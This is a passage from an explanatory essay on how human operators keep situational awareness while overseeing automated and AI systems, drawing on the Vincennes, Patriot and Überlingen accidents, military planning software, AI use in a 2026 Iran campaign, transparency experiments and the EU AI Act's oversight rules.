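An operator who has heard over the radio that an airliner is diverting around a storm would face the same difficulty. If the software labels the airliner "hostile" because of its unusual route, and has no data on the diversion, she has good reason to discount the label. If the label is based on a targeting radar that the ship detected, the diversion is irrelevant. To decide how much weight to give what she heard, she needs to know something about the information the machine has.

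### Better answers or better awareness?

None of these experiments measured situational awareness. Guo and colleagues measured pricing errors and the information in people's judgements, Holstein and colleagues studied predictions, and the simulations had no human participants. Yang and colleagues tested what radiologists could perceive in an image, but not what they understood about a patient while working with software. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) claims that AI improves people's perception of a situation by processing large amounts of data. This is plausible, but the research the paper discusses alongside the claim is about better decisions and people's willingness to let algorithms assign tasks.

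Extra inputs could affect the three levels of awareness differently. A correct "hostile" label gives the operator a fact she lacked, which should improve perception. It may do less for comprehension and projection if she does not know the reason for the label. Her screen would show the same word whether the machine had detected a targeting radar, which suggests that the aircraft may attack within minutes, or had found a match with past spying flights, which suggests that it will turn back near the border.

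Accuracy scores cannot reveal this difference, and a careless test of awareness might not either. If researchers froze a simulation and asked which aircraft were hostile, an operator could answer every question correctly by remembering the labels. The researchers would also need to ask what each aircraft was likely to do next and what evidence would show that its label was wrong.

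## What do accidents and military use show?

Accidents offer a way to test ideas from laboratory studies in situations where mistakes can hurt people. Investigators can often reconstruct what data the machine had, what the operators could see and what they believed. Because investigators mostly study failures, these cases can show how people misread a situation but not how often they do.

### An airliner that seemed to dive

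On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The airliner was climbing normally on its route to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with the crew's testimony.

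Aegis measured the airliner's altitude by radar and also received it from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers coded signals. Both sources showed a steady climb. An operator who selected the aircraft could read its altitude on a small text display at his console, but several operators remembered something other than a steady climb.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the system (feet) | Altitudes that operators recalled (feet) |
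|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 and 7,700 |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The recalled altitudes are mostly too high at long range and too low at short range, so they show the airliner descending when it was climbing. Some of this distortion probably arose after the attack. Fogarty found that the 7,800 feet one supervisor remembered was the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. But the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on air tracks to the command team, was announcing a descent before the captain fired. His reports had been correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

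By then the crew had believed for several minutes that they were tracking a fighter. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, his transponder display kept showing signals from near the airport. One was a military code that Iranian F-14s used, probably sent by an aircraft on the ground. The supervisor saw the code but not where it came from, and he reported an F-14.

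Medical officers who advised the investigation thought the coordinator had unconsciously made the later data fit this belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out only the distance, which falls as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners took it for altitude.

The ship's captain, Will Rogers, later argued that confusion over track numbers and a second aircraft had played a part. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight. Two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 380. The close match suggests they may have read the other aircraft's speed, though they could also have taken the figure from the airliner as it fell. Fogarty found that no other aircraft on the data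 link had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out a mix-up over 4474.

Differences in the data operators saw explain little of the altitude error, because the coordinator had the correct altitude on his own console. The captain's air-warfare adviser also had it on his console but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

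Rogers saw less. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, he did not normally use his console's text display, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. He depended on spoken reports, so the people making them filtered the data for him. Investigators could not recover what he and his adviser had called up on their consoles.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height.

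Operators on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner. At least one judged it to be a civil flight, although the Vincennes had announced an F-14. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat. The airliner was not heading for his ship, which limits the comparison, but the difference suggests that expectation strongly affected how people read similar data.

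The accident is evidence against any claim that correct data on a screen guarantee awareness. It is weaker evidence about machine analysis, because people, not Aegis, identified the type of aircraft.

Crowe at first repeated the error to the public, saying that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. The Navy disciplined nobody, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended letting the large screens show altitude and making the transponder display follow the selected track. The military also began research on how people make tactical decisions under stress.

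### Patriot crews with one minute to decide

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, does more of the interpretation. Its software classifies an approaching object from features such as speed, height and flight path. An MIT course presentation by Bertuccelli (2004) lists three incidents involving friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, which fired a missile at the radar without injuring anyone. On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

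In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The aircraft was descending on its way back to base in Kuwait when the Patriot system's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because it had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence because they believed a missile was coming at them.

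The crew could see the track but had almost no way to check the machine's classification independently. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board thought the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

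Inputs explain much of this outcome, but the software was also missing information, since neither it nor the crew had a transponder reply. A link to other units would have given the crew separate evidence, whereas looking harder at the radar track might only have repeated the software's mistake. Their judgement was therefore close to a noisier copy of the software's reading, and agreement from such a copy adds no evidence.

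False alarms were also a greater risk because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties against nine ballistic-missile engagements by Patriot. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 13 missiles, four of which would have been friendly aircraft. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms, so they had no reason to expect such a high proportion of them.

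The task force found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow, but much less sense when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. The task force called for more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Bertuccelli had complained a year earlier that even open reports on Patriot ignored the problems of supervising it. More control would not have helped the Tornado much unless the Patriot crew had also had better evidence or more time.

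### The instruction a controller could not see

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany involved extra inputs in the strict sense. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance unit that exchanges transponder signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, their units issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller's radar showed the aircraft but not these instructions.

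Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descended, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend too. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his own, which the Tupolev's crew followed.

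The controller believed he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take it in. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The controller repeated an instruction that had become dangerous because he could not see all the relevant information, but this does not explain why he noticed the conflict so late. His colleague was resting, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. The Tupolev's crew had both instructions and had to choose between them. The BFU found that the rules on which to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory.

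The International Civil Aviation Organization changed those rules in November 2003, before the BFU had finished its report. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, and once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Engineers later revised TCAS to reverse its instructions more reliably when one crew does the opposite of them.

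The new rule settles whether pilots follow TCAS or the controller, but it doesn't improve the controller's awareness. Controllers still learn of the manoeuvre from a radio call, which came late at Überlingen. The BFU also recommended work on sending TCAS instructions directly to controllers' screens, and some control centres now display them. Since the rule already settles whom pilots obey, the display mainly helps controllers keep other traffic out of the way and avoid confusing the pilots.

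### Battle plans in under a minute

TCAS handles a narrow problem whose geometry engineers can write down, while newer military software proposes whole plans. In DASH-3, the third of the US Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming experiments, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on plans for a simulated battle. A plan might set a bomber's route and its refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support.

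According to an official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software is up to 90% faster than traditional methods. The best systems' plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, who typically took about 19 minutes.

These are initial results, and they compare the best software with typical human performance. A 90% saving on 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, but according to the same account the software took less than one, so the figures probably come from different systems or tasks. Without knowing how many plans were judged and by what criteria, it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. Even if careful scoring narrowed the gap between 48% and 97%, it would still be impressive.

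None of these results measures situational awareness. Operators reported growing trust in the software, and one lieutenant called some of its output "80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. An operator may understand a ready-made plan less well than one she made herself, or she may use the time saved to study the plan. Researchers could test this by changing the situation partway through and asking operators with and without the software which parts of their plans would now fail.

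Even with the best system's 97% success rate, a batch of ten plans contains at least one bad plan about 26% of the time if plans fail independently (1 − 0.97¹⁰). An operator who has just approved 30 good plans in a row may not look closely at the next one, much as radiologists miss cancers more often when cancers are rare.

The operator may also have information that the software lacks. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. If the software had not received that information, its operator had to notice when a plan relied on a closed airfield.

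It is unclear how well the 97% would hold up in a war. A 2025 report on AI for military decision-making by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in conditions that differ from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston and may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can't always tell when performance has dropped.

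Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions of what an enemy will decide. Some uncertainty about the enemy will remain however much data a system has, just as no one can predict the next coin toss from thousands of earlier ones. CSET therefore advises commanders to set when, where and under what conditions staff may use such software, and to train and test its operators. These precautions are sensible, but the report's summary bases them on analysis and gives no experimental evidence that they keep operators aware.

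### What is known about AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

The US military has confirmed in general terms that it used AI in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes a March video message in which Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster". The article also cites an NBC News report that US forces were using Palantir software to identify potential targets, and that this software relied partly on Anthropic's Claude models.

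*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports what Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May. Conley said that people needed 20 to 30 minutes to give a crew top-secret intelligence about threats. With AI tools that converted the intelligence to a lower classification, it reached cockpits within two to three seconds. He said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft in 60 days by improving situational awareness. Outsiders would need that data to assess his claim.

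The claim is plausible for perception. A pilot who learns of a missile battery in three seconds would otherwise have learned of it half an hour later, perhaps after flying past it. But the warning comes from intelligence he cannot inspect, and lowering its classification may remove details about its source. Conley described people as "on the loop", supervising the process without handling every step. If the tool reports a nonexistent threat, a crew may take an unnecessary detour, but the same kind of error in a list of targets could kill people.

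The dispute over targeting centres on a missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the campaign. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports 155 deaths, while Common Dreams' earlier article reports at least 175. According to the New York Times, Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces hit the school through a targeting mistake while striking an adjacent base, which the school building had once been part of.

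None of this establishes that AI helped choose the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used the Maven Smart System, its AI targeting platform, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian state outlet Mehr News Agency, quotes a senator who said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in any targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for certain. Her remark fits poorly with the NBC report.

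The mistake could have happened without AI. If a database still listed the building as part of the base, either software or an analyst using that database could have proposed the building as a target. A second person checking the target against the same database would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the checker would have needed a separate source, such as recent images of children arriving at the building, and enough time to look at them.

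Time was the main issue at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the armed forces. Their warning deserves attention, but it is an argument about what may happen and doesn't document how officers checked targets in Iran.

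The argument is partly about staffing. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a person needs 30 minutes to verify each one properly. Verifying them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten people would have less than five minutes per target. Software that proposes targets faster leaves even less time for each one unless it also speeds up verification, for example by gathering separate evidence for the checker to examine. An approval given in five minutes may still be a real decision if the evidence is clear, so the number of approvals alone is a poor measure of human control.

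The public still lacks the facts needed to judge the campaign. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To settle whether anyone could have caught the error at Minab, investigators would need a timed record of the data in the system and a record of what the people who approved the strike had on their screens. Fogarty had the first kind of record from the Vincennes, but he could not recover what the captain and his adviser had on their screens.

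## How can an operator oversee a machine that sees more?

An operator who cannot check the evidence behind a label has to judge the machine that produced it. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) divides the awareness she needs into awareness of the task, of the machine and of the teamwork. On the early-warning aircraft, awareness of the task means knowing, for example, which tracks are heading for the border. Awareness of the machine includes knowing which sensors feed it, how old their data are and which types of aircraft it often gets wrong. Awareness of the teamwork means knowing who is doing what, such as whether the software or a colleague is watching the northern sector. The controller at Überlingen lacked this last kind because he did not know that TCAS had started instructing the same two crews.

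Teamwork awareness may become harder to maintain. The National Academies committee expected future systems to exchange tasks with people as workloads and capabilities change. An operator could then no longer rely on a division of labour learned in training, and would have to keep track of who is doing what as well as the traffic.

Endsley also separates transparency from explanation. A transparent display shows what the machine is doing now, why, and what it predicts will happen next. An explanation usually comes afterwards and describes how the machine reached an output, mainly to improve the operator's mental model for next time. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) applies the same distinction to military operations, where it expects decisions under time pressure to depend on transparency because nobody will have time to study an explanation.

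Researchers disagree about how much a display can help in those conditions. Some argue that a machine that keeps learning will stop matching what its operators learned in training, so operators need more information about it in real time. Others, including Miller in 2021, reply that people under pressure are too busy to evaluate the machine as well as the situation, so they should learn about the machine in briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards. The committee left the question open.

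### One alert, level by level

Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published the most widely used model of transparency in 2014. Its three cumulative levels are modelled on Endsley's levels of awareness but apply to the machine. In the earlier example, a track looks like an airliner, but the software labels it "hostile" because of a distant ship's reading.

Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. The display might show that the software reassessed the track 20 seconds ago, still classes it as hostile and proposes to alert a fighter patrol. The operator now knows what the machine has concluded, but has no more reason to believe it.

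At Level 2, the display also shows the machine's reasoning, which is that the ship detected a targeting radar 40 seconds ago on a bearing that passes through the track. She can check this against her own data. If the ship is 100 nautical miles from the track and its bearings are accurate to within 2 degrees, the signal could have come from anything within about 3.5 miles of the track (100 × tan 2°). If her radar shows a second aircraft two miles from the track, she has a specific reason to doubt the label. If it shows no other aircraft along the bearing, she has more reason to believe the label.

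Level 3 adds the machine's predictions and its level of uncertainty. The display might show that the aircraft will be within missile range in four minutes, and that there is a one-in-five chance the signal came from elsewhere. She can then judge whether she has time to call the ship.

She still sees only the program's description of the ship's readings, so if the ship mistook a weather radar for a targeting radar, the mistake will appear at all three levels. Level 2 helps because it breaks the label into separate claims, some of which she can test. Such testing may be impossible when a model responds to patterns in an X-ray that people cannot perceive. The software could show which part of the image mattered, but the radiologist might see nothing unusual there.

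### What the experiments found

The best overview of the evidence is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). It covers 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 search results, that compared more and less transparent versions of a machine in safety-critical fields. The oldest dated from 2014, and about half concerned military tasks. Of the nine that measured awareness, some found that transparency improved it, others found no effect, and none found a loss.

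The results depended on the operator's role.

| Operator's role | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the machine's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change | More accurate in three studies, unchanged in one; speed mixed |
| Supervises and steps in when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
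| Only monitors | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Measured in one study, no effect |

The last row is a concern because more capable machines tend to leave people with only monitoring to do. Transparency seems to help most when the operator has to use the information to make a decision, but even then it can reduce checking. In one of the proposal studies, airline pilots verified suggested diversions less often when the display was more transparent. They may have been sensibly saving effort, or they may have trusted the plan because it came with reasons.

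Experiments with professional operators show that display design matters. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. As van de Merwe and colleagues report, crews responded faster and reported lower workload when the automation's activity appeared beside the equipment it controlled. They rated their awareness higher when spoken messages gave the reason for a failure as well as naming the failed equipment. In a third experiment, crews had separate displays for an automatic system that ran the whole plant. Their awareness did not improve, and they became worse at detecting deviations in the plant, possibly because the extra screens drew their attention away from it.

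The evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. One study measured awareness with both SAGAT and a self-rating scale, and only SAGAT detected an improvement, so the nuclear crews' self-reported gain is weaker evidence than it seems.

Two later meta-analyses disagree about whether transparency helps. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes one by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and better awareness. But Rajabiyazdi, in a 2023 University of Toronto thesis, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. "Transparency" in these studies can mean a battery icon, a sentence of reasoning or a whole new screen, so an average effect may not mean much.

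Researchers have more recently tried to identify which information helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had made its calculations and what it predicted for each vehicle. With this information, students were better at telling right advice from wrong, decided faster and reported lower workload.

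In two earlier experiments by members of the same group, the improvement came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and students became more inclined to agree with the machine. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. By contrast, the National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which giving reasons raised correct use of the advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%.

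The students in the 2024 experiment could also see the vehicles' capabilities and the conditions that affected them, so they could check the software's reasoning against the data. The operator who depends on the distant ship cannot make that check. Transparency may help her more than it helped the students because she has more to learn from it, or it may help her less because she can verify less of it. The experiments do not seem to have tested directly which is true.

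### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to link each output to its source data. An operator who can open the ship's reading has access to the same input as the machine, at least for that contact. This would help most when the source is at fault, such as when a reading is an hour old. The National Academies chapter notes that Endsley and Wickens both recommend showing the raw data a system has used, so that people can recognise its limits and biases.

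Checking the machine's labels against their sources takes time. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the machine labelled 90 contacts "hostile" that the operator had read as friendly. If she takes 40 seconds to open and read each source, checking all 90 takes an hour. A link to the source is also no use if secrecy rules bar her from seeing it or if she cannot interpret it.

Marking the inputs that drove an output takes less of the operator's time. Such marks seemed to help in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues. But marks and reasons can also persuade people without informing them. The National Academies chapter cites studies in which explanations increased trust and the risk of over-reliance, even when they gave people no meaningful new information. A list of the most important inputs may also only approximate how a complex model worked.

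An operator could check samples of hidden items to see what a filter removes. Random samples are a poor way to find rare threats, as the example of 10,000 contacts showed, so she would do better to check items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the day's missed threat is among the 200 highest-scoring hidden contacts. If she checks 100 of those, she has a 25% chance of finding it, compared with about 1% if she checks 100 hidden contacts at random. She would still miss a threat that the filter had scored far below the threshold, which is probably the most dangerous kind of error.

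Engineers could check whether the filter is working by planting known test items in the raw data. Suppose they add 20 simulated threats a day. A filter that passes 95% of threats to the operator would pass 15 or fewer of the 20 on only about one day in 400. A filter that had deteriorated to 50% would do so on more than 99% of days, so a count would reveal the problem almost at once. Software can do the counting, so the operator doesn't have to. However, the test covers only threats similar to the ones the engineers thought to plant.

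### Why stated confidence helps so little

A machine could also display a confidence level with each output. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of their students this information, marking each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. It had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload, but when confidence was lower, the students took longer and rejected more of the advice, both good and bad.

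An operator who becomes more suspicious of every uncertain recommendation can lose as much as she gains. Suppose the machine marks 100 recommendations as uncertain, and 60 of them are right. If the operator then rejects an extra 20% of both the right and the wrong ones, she avoids 8 errors but rejects 12 correct recommendations. When both mistakes are equally harmful, general suspicion helps only if more than half the recommendations are wrong. Otherwise, the warning helps only if it leads her to evidence that separates the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

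Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence ratings in a task where students steered a ship to avoid collisions. In their other experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the software accounted for the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier study did, and their results were safer. But the software in the earlier study did not account for those rules, so the advice differed as well as the explanation.

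Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias than those told only how reliable the system was overall. But many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, which hurt their performance when the advice was right.

A single confidence figure also doesn't show the source of the doubt. The National Academies chapter draws on a model by Endsley and Jones that distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about what they mean, about what will happen next and about whether an action will work. If confidence is only 80% because the ship's reading is old, the operator can ask for a new one, but if it is 80% because two types of aircraft use similar radars, a new reading may not help. The display should therefore give the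 reason for the doubt.

### Handing the situation to the next person

At a change of shift, the incoming operator has not seen some of the machine's records, and the machine never recorded some of what the outgoing operator noticed. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested software that combines the machine's records with the outgoing operator's observations.

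Thirteen students each played a ten-minute game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients on a simulated hospital floor. A memory task interrupted them halfway through. They then had five minutes to write a report for whoever would take over. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, so the students' memories were the only record of some patient requests.

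The software converted the log and the student's report into two lists of facts, each with its source. It matched the lists, flagged contradictions and removed facts that later events had made outdated. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote a new report from the result. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the raw log and the student's report and simply asked it to write a handover.

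They scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much its false information would waste. The combined, structured reports saved a median of 549 units of search, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. The table gives two of the other measures, for which lower is better.

| Handover report | Median cost of false information | Median total cost |
|---|---|---|
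| Student's own | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log only, structured | 0 | 275 |
| Log and student's report, structured | 46 | 370 |
| Log and student's report, plain request | 180 | 773 |

The total combines the searching that a report leaves undone with its false information, which is given three times the weight. By this measure, the log alone did better than the log and the student's report together. Much of the false information in the structured reports came from students misremembering things that could not be checked against the log. The researchers chose the factor of three by hand and drew no conclusions from the total. But if false information does that much harm, adding a tired person's recollections could make a handover worse.

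The structured method's advantage also disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The median total cost was 203 for the plain request and 233 for the structured method, and the median share of that cost due to false information was zero for both. The structured method still records where each fact came from, which would help an investigator. But the reports did not show these sources, so a successor reading them could not have told a logged fact from a remembered one.

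Nobody took over a game using any of these reports, so the scores only estimate how useful the reports would be, and the study did not measure awareness. The scores also do not count advice. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports contained strategy, warnings or lessons learned, and the software dropped most of this. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such remarks word for word and marking them as unverified. This seems sensible, since an incoming operator could not get a warning such as "check the waiting rooms" from a log.

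### Must the operator understand the situation at all?

These remedies assume that the operator should understand the situation herself. Endsley and the National Academies committee hold this view, though they limit it to what each person's job requires. Their best argument is that such understanding helps when something happens that nobody planned for. A machine's track record and the rules for using it cover only the kinds of cases it has already handled. An operator who understands why an aircraft is there can notice that the machine is solving the wrong problem, or act sensibly after it fails.

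The evidence for this view doesn't justify its influence. Awareness scores correlate only modestly with performance, and operators can be confident in their understanding but wrong, as they were on the Vincennes. Also, no one can personally understand 10,000 contacts a day.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues place awareness in the whole system of people and equipment, and call this distributed situational awareness. Each member holds a different part of the picture, and the parts need to be compatible rather than identical. The right information must also reach the person or machine that needs it in time. This describes real teams well. The ship has the radar signal, the operator knows about the diverted airliner, and neither needs all the information the other has.

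Investigators can also use the theory to find where information failed to reach someone who needed it. At Überlingen, both crews and both TCAS units had the information that the controller lacked, so the failure lay in how it was shared. Bishop and colleagues report that Clark, Stanton and Revell used the theory to review handovers in health care, aviation, energy and other high-risk work, and found 19 techniques in use. Some hospital checklists convey an interpretation of the patient's condition, while air traffic controllers' checklists tend to list facts, such as the runway in use, and leave the incoming controller to interpret them.

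Distributed awareness explains how information should move through a system better than it explains how anyone comes to understand it. A system can hold a fact that nobody has understood. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude throughout. Supporters of distributed awareness can rightly reply that the system failed because the altitude never properly reached the captain, but somebody still had to understand what a climbing aircraft meant.

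Newer machines may make this distinction less clear, since they can interpret data as well as store it. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) argues that AI systems will need cognitive architectures that correspond to human psychology to share awareness with people. That seems too strong as a general requirement, because two TCAS units coordinate a climb and a descent with nothing resembling human psychology, and the crews need only the instruction.

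A third view is that the operator need not understand the situation as long as she knows when to rely on the machine. People take medicines without understanding their chemistry, usually with good reason. When the operator cannot see the data containing the evidence, she may decide better from the known rates and consequences of error than from her own screen, as in the example of the 18 hostile contacts.

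People are not good at this either. In an earlier ship-steering study that Pharmer and colleagues describe, participants followed advice 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time, and those who ignored it steered less safely. *Transparent Automated Advice* and similar studies have tested ways to help. Tatasciore and colleagues report that Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. Participants still accepted more wrong advice when they knew that reliability was high, even when the screen showed the reasons for the advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, software detected when people's trust was inappropriate and told them to slow down and check the display. These prompts did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but showing the machine's reasons did.

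That last result suggests that operators often need to understand something about the case to know when to rely on a machine. An operator can use an overall error rate to decide how to treat a typical contact, but an explanation can help her recognise an exception. The third view works best for frequent, similar decisions with quick feedback, where people or their organisations can learn reliable error rates. It works worst for rare events and new types of aircraft, where the case for personal understanding is strongest.

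### When the only control is a switch

Several of the remedies stop working when there is too much data or it arrives too fast. Someone has to read the links, lists of reasons, samples of hidden items and handover reports, and judging a contact before seeing the machine's label also takes time. Planted tests, automatic counts and limits set in advance keep working because they do not need a person to inspect each item.

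The National Academies committee noted that in very fast operations, an operator may only be able to switch the machine off or change its later behavior. If software makes 50 decisions a second and its operator needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and react, the software will make another 1,500 decisions before she stops it. Designers therefore have to estimate beforehand how much harm the machine could do in that time, and limit its speed or authority to match. The operator also needs a signal that something is wrong, such as a failed test or a sudden rise in alerts, from a source that does not share the machine's fault.

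Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, and be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

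These duties have not yet taken effect. They were to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as those that manage road traffic or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not protect the operator on the early-warning aircraft.

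Article 14 comes closest to the third view because it mostly requires the overseer to understand the machine and its output, and does not explicitly require her to understand the situation independently. Requiring her to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since wrong suggestions still misled physicians who had trained in AI. The two-person rule is more promising, but much less so if both people look at the same match on the same screen instead of separate evidence.

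The usefulness of a stop button also depends on how well the operator can work without the machine. She can safely switch off a program that labels tracks, but will then receive 10,000 unfiltered contacts a day and have time to examine only 300.
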